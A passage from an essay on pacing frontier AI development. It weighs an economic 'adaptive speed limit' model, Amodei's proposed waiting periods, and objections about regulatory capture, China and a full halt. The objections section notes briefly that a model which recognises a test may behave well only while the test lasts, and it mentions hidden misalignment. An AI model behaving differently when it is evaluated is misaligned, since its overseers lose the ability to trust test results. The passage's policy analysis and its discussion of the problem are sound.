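A made-up example shows why a firm might expand a technology when society would be better off waiting. Suppose the technology has an 80% chance of being good, with a benefit to society of 100, and a 20% chance of being dangerous, with a harm of 300. Expanding it at once has an expected value to society of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Suppose waiting a year would reduce the benefit by a tenth but reveal whether the technology was dangerous, so that society expanded it only if it was good. Waiting then has an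 expected value of 0.8 × 90 = 72. A firm that keeps all the gains but bears a tenth of the harm can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74 from expanding now and 72 from waiting. It will therefore expand now, leaving society with an expected value of 20 instead of 72.

Koh and Sanguanmoo find that an "adaptive speed limit" gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows and however much its interests differ from society's. At each moment the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose if it were in charge, and it moves the cap as it learns more. The firm may go slower, perhaps because it has learned something worrying or wants to keep its options open, and society benefits from that caution too. Among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never later want to replace when the technology can have only a finite number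 of levels.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the technology is either good or bad, that its scale can only increase, and that the regulator can observe the scale and enforce the cap. It also assumes a single firm, which knows at least as much as the regulator and would itself lose something if the technology proved harmful. The assumption that scale can only increase does not fully fit AI, because a company can switch off a model that it keeps on its own machines, though not one that others have downloaded or stolen. The assumption of a single firm matters more, because competition is the main reason AI companies give for not slowing down.

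The model leaves open what to measure and how high to set the cap. But it supports letting an agency lengthen the wait, as Amodei proposes, rather than fixing it at 60 days, because a limit that never changes in response to new evidence isn't adaptive.

### Arguments against slowing down

A law outlined by the head of a leading AI company invites suspicion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable because a rich company can easily pay for evaluators and auditors and withstand a two-month wait, while a smaller rival would face the same burdens just as it caught up. Also, most of the people who know enough to write capability thresholds work for the companies that the thresholds would bind.

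Amodei's outline answers part of this. It covers only companies at or near the frontier, and a delay on significantly stronger models holds back the leader more than the followers. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he also says that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that companies should stay liable for harm even if they complied with federal rules. Those positions would cost Anthropic money, but they don't solve the problem of expertise. A government that relied on Anthropic or OpenAI to write its thresholds would have the same problem the FAA has with Boeing, so it would need its own staff before new powers would be of much use.

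Others doubt that the company means it. After Anthropic made an earlier proposal for a coordinated slowdown, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". The postponed run and the 14-day wait are some evidence against that view, though both are small and Anthropic can end them at any time. A binding law would have the same effect whatever its supporters' motives.

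The argument about China is harder to answer. Amodei estimates, according to Parekh, that leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Lifland's figures are right, a 60- to 90-day wait could shorten that lead by up to five months, and the 15% cap could eliminate it. Amodei replies that the United States has room for reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, mainly tighter controls on chip exports. His reply is plausible for the waiting period but not for the cap, unless China slows down too. Companies could also protect the lead by using part of any delay to secure their models, since a rival that stole a finished model would gain far more than 60 days.

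A skeptic who accepts every safety concern could also object that waiting won't produce better tests. Anthropic's tests of automated research had saturated by August, and a model that can recognize a test may behave well for as long as the test lasts. In the made-up example above, a year's wait that revealed nothing would reduce the value of the technology from 20 to 18, so waiting would be a mistake. The FDA derived its two months of follow-up from evidence, but no one has done the same for the 60 to 90 days.

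I think this is the best objection to a fixed wait, but it doesn't apply equally to all dangers. annawang points out that some problems are hard to find in a short test, such as those that involve long tasks, memory or many copies of a model working together. Extra weeks would help companies find those problems and fix security flaws. Extra time helps with hidden misalignment only if somebody uses it to develop new methods, so a law should require companies to say beforehand what they will do during the wait.

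Another view is that the effort would do more good after release. Doctors found the rarest vaccine harms only by watching millions of people, and some AI failures may likewise appear only in wide use. Lorica argues that the share of AI development done by AI and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance. That is a good reason to fund monitoring, but monitoring after release comes too late for a model that a company has used internally for months, and it cannot bring back weights that people have downloaded. A company could also use the waiting period to set up and test the monitoring. The FDA similarly required a safety plan from Pfizer when it authorized the vaccine.

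### The case for a halt

Other critics think all these measures are far too weak. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. In his view, the only safe choice is to stop the car. He assumes, optimistically, that self-improving AI would need about six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

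Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He doubts researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, so he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to use the pause to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

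Amodei opposes a pause partly because he worries about authoritarian states. He also does not want to give up the benefits of AI, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Leicht objects on more practical grounds that a country might halt its progress and then have to resume later in a worse position.

The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is, so no estimate of delay can settle it. A waiting period with a power to block might be enough if a few months of careful work would make the next models safe, but none of the measures in the table would provide nearly enough time if the work takes many years. METR doubts whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which is a reason to be less confident in a short delay but doesn't show how long a sufficient one would be.

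Even so, both camps need some of the same oversight systems. A halt would fail if companies could keep training on undeclared chips, so companies would have to disclose their compute and auditors would have to be able to check those disclosures. Lifland supports embedded evaluators and mandatory testing, and he values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice. If companies built these systems now, a government that later decided on a halt would not have to create them in an emergency.
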